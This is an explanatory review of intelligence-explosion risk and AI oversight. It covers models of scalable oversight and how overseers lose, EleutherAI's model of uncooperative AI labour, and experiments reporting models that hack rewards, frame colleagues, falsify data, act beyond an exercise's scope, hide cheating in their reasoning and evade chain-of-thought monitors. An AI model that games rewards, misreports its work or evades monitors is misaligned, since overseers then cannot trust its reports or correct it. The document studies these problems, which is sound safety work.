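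The head start that the trusted systems would need depends on how much extra work it takes to keep AI aligned as it becomes more capable. Greenblatt says this work could be negligible or ten times the effort that goes into capabilities. He guesses that after a good handover, AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead over rivals, such as a month. That estimate excludes the risk of a bad handover, and he thinks avoiding scheming is a large part of what makes a good one difficult.

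Developers could test a system's research by giving it problems whose answers they know but have never published. A scheming system would try to pass those tests too, so Greenblatt's plan needs some other way to rule out scheming first. People must therefore solve part of the alignment problem before they can trust AI systems with the rest.

One of the people behind AI 2040, a scenario about reaching superintelligence more slowly, concedes in *AI 2040 Plan A* that AI systems may not become philosophically competent enough for a handover by default, and that making them so may be very difficult. The scenario deals with this largely by allowing more time. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the proposed deal, under which the United States and China would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions and superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within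 a few years. Many people would then have years of experience with roughly human-level systems before they had to trust any of them. The deal would make a handover much more promising, but only by preventing an intelligence explosion, so it would not reduce the probability of losing control if one happened anyway.

### The case that change will be gradual

Some researchers expect people to have plenty of time even without such a deal. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

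Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt the products. Narayanan's slides on the essay use the example of programming. Large language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product built on them. Individuals who use the editor to create simple apps are early adopters, and society may take much longer to adapt fully. A laboratory can invent new methods rapidly while hospitals, banks and governments are still adapting to the previous generation of products.

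If AI spreads like this, its failures should show up while they are still small, and people can respond as they do to unsafe cars or insecure software. The essay recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, and its companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes resilience as policymaking that lets society adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would do a lot of harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

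They present all this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Someone could agree with them about the median and still think there was a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion. The historical comparison is a reason to lower the probability of an explosion, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people would keep control if AI stopped following the pattern of electricity.

Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, give a reason to expect slow change even when machines surpass individual humans. They distinguish intelligence from "techne", the ability to solve problems using things such as tools. Human intelligence has hardly changed over recorded history, but human techne has improved enormously. Techne also varies more from person to person than intelligence does, so they expect machines to overtake human techne over a long period, during which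 human organisations could control them. The distinction is useful, but an AI system inside a modern company would start with a great deal of techne because it could use existing software and scientific knowledge.

The time experiments take is another possible source of delay. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) that Archimedes could not have discovered relativity, however clever he was, because he lacked centuries of mathematics and measurements. A superintelligence would likewise start with the knowledge of its time. If it needed a new weapon or manufacturing technology to take over, it would have to test its ideas in the physical world, and thinking faster would not make cells grow or materials age faster.

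Luuk models this as a search through untested hypotheses. With probability β, the searcher picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks one at random, and a share r of the hypotheses are productive. The chance that any given test is productive is

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

Suppose r is 10%. A searcher with β = 0.1 makes progress on 19% of its tests, while a far more intelligent one with β = 0.9 makes progress on 91%. If a technology required 20 discoveries in a row and each test took a month, the first would need almost nine years on average and the second about 22 months. A perfect searcher would still need 20 months. The more intelligent searcher can never be faster by a factor greater than the ratio of the two values of β, which is nine here.

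In Luuk's simulations, a perfect searcher needed 9.4 units of time in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one. Adding steps that required slow authorisation cut the highly intelligent searcher's advantage over the ordinary one in the digital setting from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Waiting for authorisation took up a larger share of the more intelligent searcher's time because it spent so little on bad ideas.

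These results illustrate the argument more than they test it, because the model fixes the time per test in advance. Each test in the main physical setting takes 100 times as long as in the digital one, so a gap of roughly that size was almost inevitable. A superintelligence might run thousands of experiments at once, design one that settled several questions, or find answers in existing data. Luuk answers the last point with the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 but did not detect until 2012. But they had good reason to take the prediction seriously long before they detected the particle, and someone planning a takeover could sometimes act on a well-supported guess.

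A delay also helps only if people use it to correct the system. An AI system that had to wait two years for laboratory results could spend those years behaving perfectly while making itself harder to replace. The extra time would be valuable to its developers, but they would still need a method for detecting the problem.

### An explosion inside one company

An AI company's own researchers can use its improved software without waiting for anyone outside the company to buy or approve it. The decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take would therefore do little to slow the kind of software-driven explosion that Chan and colleagues describe.

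This adoption has already begun. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that the leading American AI companies would each expand their effective workforces from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of them AI systems. If this happened, the wider economy could look much the same in the meantime. Alexander expects superhuman AI to arrive before most businesses have finished adopting human-level AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI normal.

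Luuk also concedes much of the point. In a purely digital setting, an AI system can run many tests quickly and in parallel, so the limit imposed by physical experiments hardly applies. He grants that existing knowledge might be enough for a catastrophe if a system could get control of something dangerous. The need for physical experiments could still delay a takeover that depended on new technology. But by then the system might already be a superintelligence, and its developers would have missed the period when it was easiest to correct.

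Even inside one company, though, each round of the feedback loop takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses this "generation time" mathematically. AI progress can head towards infinite speed at a fixed date only if the generation time rapidly shrinks towards zero. Without that, progress can still grow faster than exponentially. If a company needed three months to train each new system, it could examine every system before allowing it to work on the next, and four careful examinations a year might be manageable. They would be less reassuring if each system was vastly more capable than the one before, because the examiners would have little experience with anything like it.

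Defenders of gradual change can reply that an AI system in a data centre does not yet control anything outside it. That is true, and it is why Luuk recommends restricting AI systems' permissions and having separate people approve critical actions. But such restrictions would be hardest to maintain inside the company, because automated researchers need access to code, computing power and the training of new models. A misaligned system that could influence its successor's goals would not need to take control of the outside world immediately.

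A company could require human approval before any system trained its successor. This would delay the most capable systems the most, as in Luuk's simulations. Luuk expects commercial pressure to weaken approval steps that slow work down. The pressure would be strongest in the middle of an explosion, when the company could lose as much progress in a few weeks' delay as it would in several years' delay today.

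## Mathematical models of oversight

An approval step protects people only if the approver can tell a safe AI system from a dangerous one. During an intelligence explosion, the approver would often be less capable than the system under review, and the gap could widen with every generation of AI. Several researchers have built mathematical models of this problem since 2025. The percentages these models produce depend on quantities that are hard to measure, but the models help show which quantities matter.

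### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between two AI systems. The overseer tries to catch its opponent doing something forbidden, and the opponent, which is usually more capable, tries to get away with it. Each has an Elo rating, the measure of playing strength used in chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

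p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins about 24% of games, and one 400 points behind wins about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game, and a system that is better at most things may be no better at spotting a liar. Engels and colleagues therefore use a curve with three phases to relate general ability, g, to skill at the game. Below a threshold g₁, a system is too weak to play properly, and small improvements don't change its rating. Between g₁ and a second threshold g₂, its rating rises by α points for every point of general ability. Above g₂, it plays as well as possible, so further ability doesn't raise its rating.

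Engels and colleagues tested the curve on a simple game in which two players take turns adding one to four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it. The researchers measured the models' general ability by their scores on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by which answers people prefer. The results roughly followed the three phases, and the strongest models found the perfect strategy and stopped improving.

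The upper plateau could strongly affect whether a superintelligence can be overseen. If escaping from a well-designed system were like noughts and crosses, in which two perfect players always draw, even a far more capable AI could not beat a competent overseer. But if overseers reached their plateau while their opponents were still improving, making the overseers more capable would not help.

Engels and colleagues then had language models play four games that resemble oversight more closely:

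- In Debate, the overseer judges which of two AI debaters is right.
- In Mafia, a group of villagers tries to identify an enemy hiding among them.
- In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a fault that another model has hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, the overseer tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer, while a third model decides what happens.

More capable models were better overseers in Debate, Mafia and Wargames. Their opponents hardly improved with capability in Debate and Wargames, and improved more slowly than the overseers in Mafia. Backdoor Code was more worrying because general capability helped opponents much more than it helped overseers. More capable opponents produced working faults more often, but they were no better at concealing them.

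Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability. This advice is useful if developers can determine how a system is able to challenge its overseer, but a system trying to escape might find a different way.

### A chain of overseers

A human cannot directly check a system that is vastly more capable than any person, but could perhaps check one that is slightly more capable. If that system proves trustworthy, it could check a slightly better one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step must succeed, so they multiply the probabilities:

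P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Shorter steps make each game easier to win but add more games that the overseers could lose. Suppose a system is 800 points more capable than its overseer, and a point of general ability is worth a point in the game to either side. Suppose also that the game gives overseers an 800-point advantage over opponents of equal ability. If the overseer checks the system directly, the two are evenly matched and the overseer succeeds half the time. With five steps of 160 points, each overseer is 640 points ahead and wins 97.5% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds about 88% of the time. With ten steps, the figure falls to about 85%.

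A chain of overseers does not help if the game favours neither side. An overseer facing a 400-point gap has a 9% chance of succeeding in one step. Splitting the gap in half gives two steps with a 24% chance each, or less than 6% overall. Dividing a gap into smaller steps can make it manageable only if each overseer has a large enough advantage over a system slightly better than itself.

Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the results of their four games and calculated the best number of steps for each. Their estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability, which on Chatbot Arena means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven, were as follows:

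| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is much higher than those of the other games, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. Oversight by debate has therefore almost stopped working. Random players almost never win the other games. Success rates fall further as the gap grows.

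These numbers are evidence that oversight will not scale easily, but they do not mean that people would lose control of a superintelligence nine times out of ten. Engels and colleagues told the models to act as adversaries rather than training models that really have hostile aims. The games were also simple. For example, a person could often have spotted the hidden faults, which only had to get past automated tests. Developers can also lose one game without losing control, since they may later find a fault they missed.

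The chains are also hypothetical, because Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and then multiplied their success rates. This assumes that the steps are independent. If each of ten independent steps has a 95% chance of success, all ten succeed about 60% of the time. If the same rare circumstances caused every failure, the chain could succeed almost 95% of the time. If each overseer passed on small errors that made the next one less reliable, the chain could succeed much less than 60% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the fitted lines continue without a plateau.

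### The Compton constant and the half-life of control

Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic games will eventually yield an estimate of the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligence. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, he and his colleagues supposedly estimated the chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and he supported the test because the chance was small enough.

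Nobody seems sure how small a chance Arthur Compton gave of the first nuclear test igniting the atmosphere. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, put it at less than three in 100,000. The May 2025 Guardian article *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, archived by News Sniffer, gives odds of slightly less than one in three million, which Compton mentioned in a 1959 interview. The figures differ by a factor of about 90.

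The word "constant" is also misleading, because the chance of losing control depends partly on what developers do, whereas the chance of igniting the atmosphere depended on physics. A company that spent another year testing its system might have a different Compton constant from one that did not.

According to the same Guardian article, Max Tegmark, the physicist who wrote the paper with three of his students, made calculations like Compton's and found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The figure is much quoted, including in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. But posing an existential threat is different from escaping human control, and a threat need not come true. The paper gives no value for the constant. Its failure rates for Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames are all close to 90%, but it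 does not offer them as estimates of it. Tegmark's figure is therefore best read as his judgement about a related danger, not as a measurement of the chance of losing control.

Even a good value for the constant would cover only one attempt at oversight. If people have to succeed repeatedly, at intervals of τ, and a single failure is permanent, the probability that they still have control at time t is

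P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

where p is the chance of failure each time. The half-life of control is the time after which this probability has fallen to one half:

t½ = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

If people face the risk once a year, the half-life is 6.6 years when p is 10% and about 69 years when p is 1%. Engels and colleagues mention an American standard under which a nuclear reactor should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. A superintelligence that met this standard would give a half-life of about 6,900 years.

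An intelligence explosion could shorten the half-life even if each new system were no more dangerous than the last. If the 1% risk came with every new generation of AI, and generations arrived monthly instead of yearly, the half-life would fall from 69 years to less than six. Limiting how often developers train a new system could therefore help as much as making each one safer.

The formula also implies that if p stays constant, control will eventually fail, however small p is. But p might change. If it starts at 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance of keeping control forever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81%. This example shows numerically how Greenblatt's "Basin of Good Deference" would work, even from a fairly dangerous start.

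### When oversight competes for labour

Overseers will improve only if someone works on improving them, and the same automated researchers could work on making AI more capable instead. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) models this competition. Most of the paper treats progress as ideas that arrive at random times, but its model of the race between oversight and capability is deterministic.

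Let A be the quality of AI software, as in the model of Chan and colleagues, and let S be the quality of oversight. Automated research labour is proportional to A. A share θ of it goes to oversight, and the rest goes to capability:

growth rate of A = c × [(1 − θ)kA]^λ × A^(−β)

growth rate of S = c_S × (θkA)^(λ_S) × S^(−β_S)

As before, λ stands for the returns to extra labour and β for how quickly research gets harder. λ_S and β_S are their counterparts for oversight research, while k, c and c_S are constants.

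Li and colleagues prove that if the share of labour θ is fixed, the behaviour of the ratio S/A as capability heads towards infinity depends on two differences, λ_S − β_S for oversight and λ − β for capability. If the difference is smaller for oversight, S/A falls towards zero. If it is larger, S/A rises without limit. The share of labour determines where the ratio ends up only when the two differences are equal.

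With the central estimates of Chan and colleagues, λ − β is 0.39 for capability research. Suppose oversight research benefits just as much from extra labour (λ_S = λ = 1.40) but becomes harder slightly faster (β_S = 1.20, compared with β = 1.01). The difference for oversight is then 0.20, and capability eventually outpaces oversight whether developers devote 1% or 99% of their labour to oversight. If β_S were 0.90, oversight would eventually outpace capability in both cases.

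Li and colleagues warn against concluding from this that safety budgets are pointless. A larger budget can keep oversight ahead for longer, which gives people more time to intervene, and a real explosion would stop long before infinity. But the result does suggest that spending more on a kind of oversight research that quickly gets harder is a poor substitute for finding a kind that does not.

Developers could also move labour to oversight gradually as AI improves. This slows capability research, and if they move enough, growth becomes exponential instead of explosive. With the same central estimates, they would need to divert 47% of the labour by the time AI software was ten times as good as today's, and 85% by the time it was a thousand times as good.

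One might expect this to solve the problem, since there would be no explosion and most researchers would be working on oversight. Li and colleagues give an example in which it does not. They set λ = 2 and β = 1 for capability, and λ_S = 1 and β_S = 2 for oversight. Developers divert just enough labour to keep capability growing exponentially. If A and S both start at 1, then

S² = 3 + 2A − 4√A

When A reaches 100, 90% of the labour goes to oversight, but S is only about 12.8. When A reaches 10,000, the share is 99% and S is about 140. Oversight has fallen from parity with capability to 1.4% of it, even though nearly all the labour now goes to oversight. Each advance in oversight makes the next one so much harder that S grows only about as fast as the square root of the available labour.

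Preventing an explosion therefore does not guarantee that oversight will keep up. Li and colleagues chose the example's values to make this point, so it proves nothing further. It is also unclear how high S/A needs to be for adequate oversight. Checking a mathematical proof usually takes less ability than finding it, so oversight that was falling behind might still be good enough. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the ratio can be used to judge whether oversight is adequate.

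### When some AI labour undermines oversight

Li and colleagues assume that AI systems assigned to oversight improve it. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, describes a model in which some of these systems make oversight worse. The paper examines whether the AI labour that builds future AI systems will remain mostly cooperative.

In this model, work is uncooperative if later auditors would object to it after a sufficiently thorough review and it tends to make future AI systems uncooperative too. A single system can do both kinds of work. Uncooperative work leads to more uncooperative work, and cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Humans and cooperative AI systems find and fix some misbehaviour, while uncooperative systems develop ways to avoid detection. Monitoring becomes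 harder as AI systems grow more complicated, even if none of them tries to hide anything.

Leaving out human labour, and assuming that developers redirect the misbehaving labour they catch to cooperative work, the uncooperative share of new work is

(1 − O) × (k_c × q_c + k_u × q_u)

Here q_c and q_u are the current shares of cooperative and uncooperative work, k_c is the rate of leakage, and k_u is how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work. O is the share of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed.

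Suppose 5% of work is uncooperative, 6% of cooperative effort leaks, and both kinds of work reproduce equally well. If developers have fixed a third of the misbehaviour, the uncooperative share of new work is 2/3 × (0.06 × 0.95 + 0.05), or about 7.1%, which is above the initial 5%, so the problem is growing. If they have fixed two-thirds of it, the share is about 3.6% and the problem is shrinking. In the full model, a gradual decline can become self-reinforcing, because O can fall as uncooperative work increases, leaving less labour for monitoring and more for evasion.

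EleutherAI's model starts with an uncooperative share of 5%, half of which developers can observe. On the central path, the share passes 10% when AI labour contributes about ten times as much to AI development as human labour does, and it eventually settles at around 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high-risk. The model is less reliable above that level because it leaves out how people might respond if they noticed a large problem, and how a large uncooperative workforce might affect the cooperative one.

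Small changes in the assumptions can alter the outcome. According to the companion post *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, uncooperative work would only have to reproduce itself 3–4% more effectively for the central path to end in a complete takeover. Its share would stay below 10% if it reproduced itself about 30% less effectively, or if the rate of leakage were halved.

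Developers could also improve the outcome by tripling their monitoring effort, which would keep the uncooperative share below 10%. Fixing known problems faster would help less, since developers can only fix problems they have found. Fixing them six times as fast would just keep the share below 10%, and even extremely fast repair would leave it at about 8%. If the model is roughly right, a developer with limited money should spend more of it on finding problems than on fixing known ones faster.

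EleutherAI also ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The uncooperative share stayed at or below 10% in 35% of these simulated worlds. The simulations are better for comparing policies than for estimating the probability of disaster. The 35% result doesn't imply a 65% chance that humanity loses control, because EleutherAI chose the ranges for the uncertain values, often with little evidence, and an uncooperative share above 10% is not yet a loss of control.

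In the model, a good safety record is encouraging but cannot show that people are safe. The chance of a good outcome rises from 35% to 60% if the observed rate of misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI labour has just become as important as human labour in AI development. If the observed rate is higher than today's, the chance falls to 29%. But for every simulated path that ended well, there was another that ended badly even though its observed rate always stayed within two percentage points of the first path's.

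A sudden change would be easier to notice than a gradual one. If a new generation of AI systems were much less cooperative than the last, it would need time to develop better ways of hiding, and the observed rate would jump in the meantime. This makes scenarios in which AI turns hostile abruptly somewhat less worrying, provided the new systems do not already know how to evade the existing monitors.

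The weakest assumption is probably that all misbehaviour reproduces itself. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a simpler account of the model, acknowledges that uncooperative AI systems cannot yet sustain themselves without human help. EleutherAI expects this to change but does not know by how much. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5% instead of 25%. The central result depends more on this guess about the future than on anything researchers have observed.

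### Recognising an explosion while it happens

Governments that wanted to pause AI research once an explosion began would need to know that it had begun. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows why measurements of growth may not tell them. He writes the speed of progress as a function f(A) of the current level of AI capability. The time needed to reach infinite capability is then

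t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

where the integral runs from the present level to infinity. If t* is finite, the curve shoots up to infinity at a definite date. Otherwise, it never does.

The integral covers every future level of capability, but observers can measure f only at levels that AI has already reached. Progress that looks explosive today may slow, and slow progress may accelerate. If f(A) is A × log A, capability grows at an ever-increasing rate but never becomes infinite. If f(A) is A × (log A)², capability becomes infinite at a fixed date. Noisy data from a short period could fit either formula. Even if monthly growth rates rose from 10% to 20% to 30%, growth could keep accelerating in this way for ever without capability becoming infinite. Ord therefore concludes that, without strong assumptions about the shape of f, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is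 under way. Such measurements can still provide some evidence.

He does not expect any real system to become infinitely capable. People could notice years of progress happening within months without knowing whether it would continue, and that would be reason enough to worry about control. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

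Randomness makes detection harder still. In the main model of Li and colleagues, an observer sees each new idea arrive and must decide whether ideas are arriving at a steady or rising rate. The observer has unrealistic advantages, such as knowing the initial rate and exactly how much each idea would speed things up. If each idea improves AI software by 1%, the observer needs 130 ideas to keep the chance of error below 5%. Those ideas take less than seven months to arrive on average, which leaves about ten months before the model's explosion. If each idea doubles the quality of AI software, the observer needs only nine, but they take more than 17 months to arrive, which leaves less than two months.

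Warning time therefore depends on whether progress comes in small steps or large ones. Li and colleagues stress that these dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Real observers would see papers and new AI systems, but not every useful idea, as observers in the model do. They could also look inside companies to see how much research AI was doing, which the model leaves out. Governments would be unwise to rely on growth curves alone.

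### Inputs that nobody has measured

Better data on growth would still leave most of the oversight parameters in these models unknown. Nobody has measured λ_S or β_S, which determine whether oversight keeps pace with capabilities in the model of Li and colleagues, and doing so would require an agreed unit of oversight. Researchers can measure progress in capabilities by how much less computing power a new method needs to reach the same score, but they have no similar way to tell whether oversight is twice as good as it was last year.

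No one has measured how Engels and colleagues' ratings would change in contests between real overseers and highly capable systems with hostile aims of their own. Tests on current models could provide some of the data, but extrapolating to superintelligence would still require assuming that the trends continue. Researchers would also need to test whole chains of overseers to find out how one failure affects the next.

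EleutherAI has the most concrete plan for filling the gaps in its model, which include leakage, self-propagation and the share of misbehaviour that monitors miss. It wants developers to keep old AI systems and records of their work, and to audit them again with newer methods. If an audit in 2026 found misbehaviour in 2.5% of a system's tasks, and later audits of the same system found it in 4%, then 4.8%, then 4.9%, the true rate would probably be about 5%, and the original audit would have missed about half. In published evaluations of Anthropic's models, newer audits have already found more misbehaviour in old systems, as EleutherAI's model predicts.

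The method has two weaknesses. Later audits might agree with each other because they all miss the same thing. Even a perfect audit would describe an old system, which would be least useful during an intelligence explosion, when several newer generations might have replaced that system before the results arrived. EleutherAI suggests that developers could build new AI with older systems whose behaviour they understand better, instead of always using the latest ones. That would make the audits more relevant, but developers would lose some of the speed that made automated research attractive.

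## Experiments on training and supervising AI systems

EleutherAI's model depends heavily on leakage, the rate at which cooperative AI work accidentally produces uncooperative systems. Nobody can measure that rate for systems that don't exist yet, but researchers can train existing models, examine what they learn beyond what they were trained to do, and test how well people or other models can supervise them.

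### Whether reward hacking spreads

Reward hacking is when a model scores well on a training or test measure without doing what the designers meant to reward. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that exits and reports success before any test has run. Training then reinforces this just as it would reinforce a correct solution. The model might learn only a trick for programming tasks, or it might learn to cheat on any scored task. It might even learn to generally disregard what its developers want.

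Some experiments suggest that training a model to misbehave in one way can make it misbehave in many others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code or give harmful advice found that the models became more likely to express a desire to rule over humanity. But as *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* points out, developers are unlikely to train models on such blatantly harmful examples. Reward hacking is a more realistic test because it can enter ordinary training unnoticed. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* describes models that were trained on fairly harmless hacks and then also used hacks that required causing serious harm.

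In 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack rewards in its own training environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this at the UK government's AI Security Institute, using openly available models. They trained four models on programming problems with three built-in loopholes. In one version, they described the loopholes in the instructions and asked the models not to use them. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented blog posts and research papers, that described the loopholes.

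All four models learned to hack in the first version, and two did in the second. Other misconduct was much less consistent. The worst model in the second version misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across six tests, but it framed a colleague 65% of the time in one test and averaged about 2.4% on the other five. When the researchers repeated the training with a different random seed, the rate of framing fell to 39%. Two of the four models already misbehaved more after training on the documents alone, before they had learned to hack.

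Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found even less spread. They trained two large open models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, on a wider range of programming tasks and let them discover the hacks for themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and once got round the tests by replacing a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more often in environments they had not trained on. But their scores stayed near zero on the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's study, except for one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before the training.

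The two models did not become relentless in pursuing reward either. In unfamiliar environments, they often tried the first exploit they came up with and then gave up, even when a little exploration would have revealed an easy way to cheat.

It is not clear why the studies disagree. GPT-OSS and Kimi both develop emergent misalignment when researchers train them on examples of insecure code, so they are not immune to it. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a model which learns many different hacks may learn them as a set of tools, whereas one that learns a few may come to treat cheating as part of its character. They also say they may not have trained their models hard enough. One commenter on their post says several earlier attempts to produce broad misalignment in this way failed and were never published. If so, the published studies make the effect look more common than it is.

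However, tests of behaviour can miss changes inside a model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o to hack rewards, and it gave no misaligned answers on their main test. But on the same questions, a pattern of internal activity that they associate with toxic personas became stronger, while remaining weaker than in broadly misaligned models. This might be an early sign of misaligned behaviour, or it might never affect what the model does.

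Overall, models that learn to cheat tend to cheat on other tasks where they can see how to raise their score, but they do not reliably become hostile to people. Cheating is less frightening than hostility, but it would still be a serious problem during an intelligence explosion. An automated researcher that fakes a safety result to raise its score could mislead its developers as badly as one that fakes it out of malice.

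### Whether penalties remove misconduct or hide it

Developers can penalise cheating only when they detect it, so a model can avoid the penalty either by cheating less or by cheating in ways that are harder to notice. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a widely used method of training models on human feedback, thinks both happen. In the lectures he published with Wiblin, he argues that penalised models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that developers cannot yet rely on any of the available fixes.

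Golechha and colleagues found a form of concealment they had not been looking for. In some runs, they used a standard penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. These models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Models trained without the penalty reasoned openly about hacking and misbehaved more in other tests. A developer who relied on the reasoning and the other tests would have thought the penalty made the models more honest.

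Telling a model not to cheat may achieve little if training continues to reward cheating. Partway through one run, Yudelson and Ivanov added an instruction that strongly condemned reward hacking. The model cheated less for a while, then went back to cheating as before, without ever mentioning the instruction.

Training can reduce misconduct in tests, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the company's flagship model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its past coding work and had both models continue them in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations for serious misconduct, such as deleting stored data without approval, compared with 73 of Sol's.

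Astra might have behaved better because it was better aligned, or because it more often recognised that it was in a test. Its written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. Awareness stated in the reasoning therefore cannot explain the improvement, although unstated awareness might.

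Apollo Research also tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI published the results. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified no data in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

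Models can become more aware of being tested even when developers are not training them to behave better. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI studied training against covert misconduct. Their work included a separate training run focused on capabilities, during which the model became more aware of being tested. This suggests that tests may become less informative simply because models become more capable.

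In another set of simulations that OpenAI reports, AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra pursued targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clearer instructions can evidently prevent a lot of misconduct, but they would be harder to write for an automated researcher working for months on unforeseen problems. AISI could not tell how far Astra's behaviour depended on its suspicion that the targets were simulated. In separate tests, AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

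Good test results have been misleading at least once. After its models took unauthorised actions on real networks, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, but developers can only test for problems they know to look for.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers can learn more from a test if they can see why a model acted as it did. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a second model can monitor that reasoning for signs of misconduct. Monitoring is particularly useful for detecting sandbagging, because the reasoning may reveal whether a model botched an experiment on purpose.

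Researchers did not expect this check to last forever. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called it valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

A year later, OpenAI reported that monitoring had become substantially harder with Astra. In its tests, monitors answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer, and OpenAI compared their verdicts with the truth. The score accounted for both missed cases and false alarms, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch all misconduct but be useless. Some monitors saw only Astra's reasoning, some only its actions and outputs, and others both.

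Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol in most comparisons. This was largely because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes almost none, so the gap narrowed when it wrote more. In some tests, longer reasoning did not help the monitors. For example, when a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, Astra justified the answers in its reasoning on grounds that seemed unrelated to that opinion. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but those that saw everything generally did worse.

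OpenAI also measured how well the models could control the form of their reasoning when instructed to, for instance by using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. This matters because a model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to make it misleading. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to, although apparently not on tasks that required it to write out its reasoning.

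AISI's tests suggest that the length of the tasks Astra can complete without written reasoning may also have grown about tenfold. As that length increases, monitors have to rely more on a model's actions, which are often not enough to distinguish sabotage from an honest mistake.

OpenAI does not know why Astra gained so much control over its reasoning. The company is fairly confident that it did not directly reward the model for the content of its reasoning, and it is investigating whether the change can be undone. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the results show that auditors need methods that do not depend on a model's written reasoning. Monitoring a network's internal activity is one possible method.

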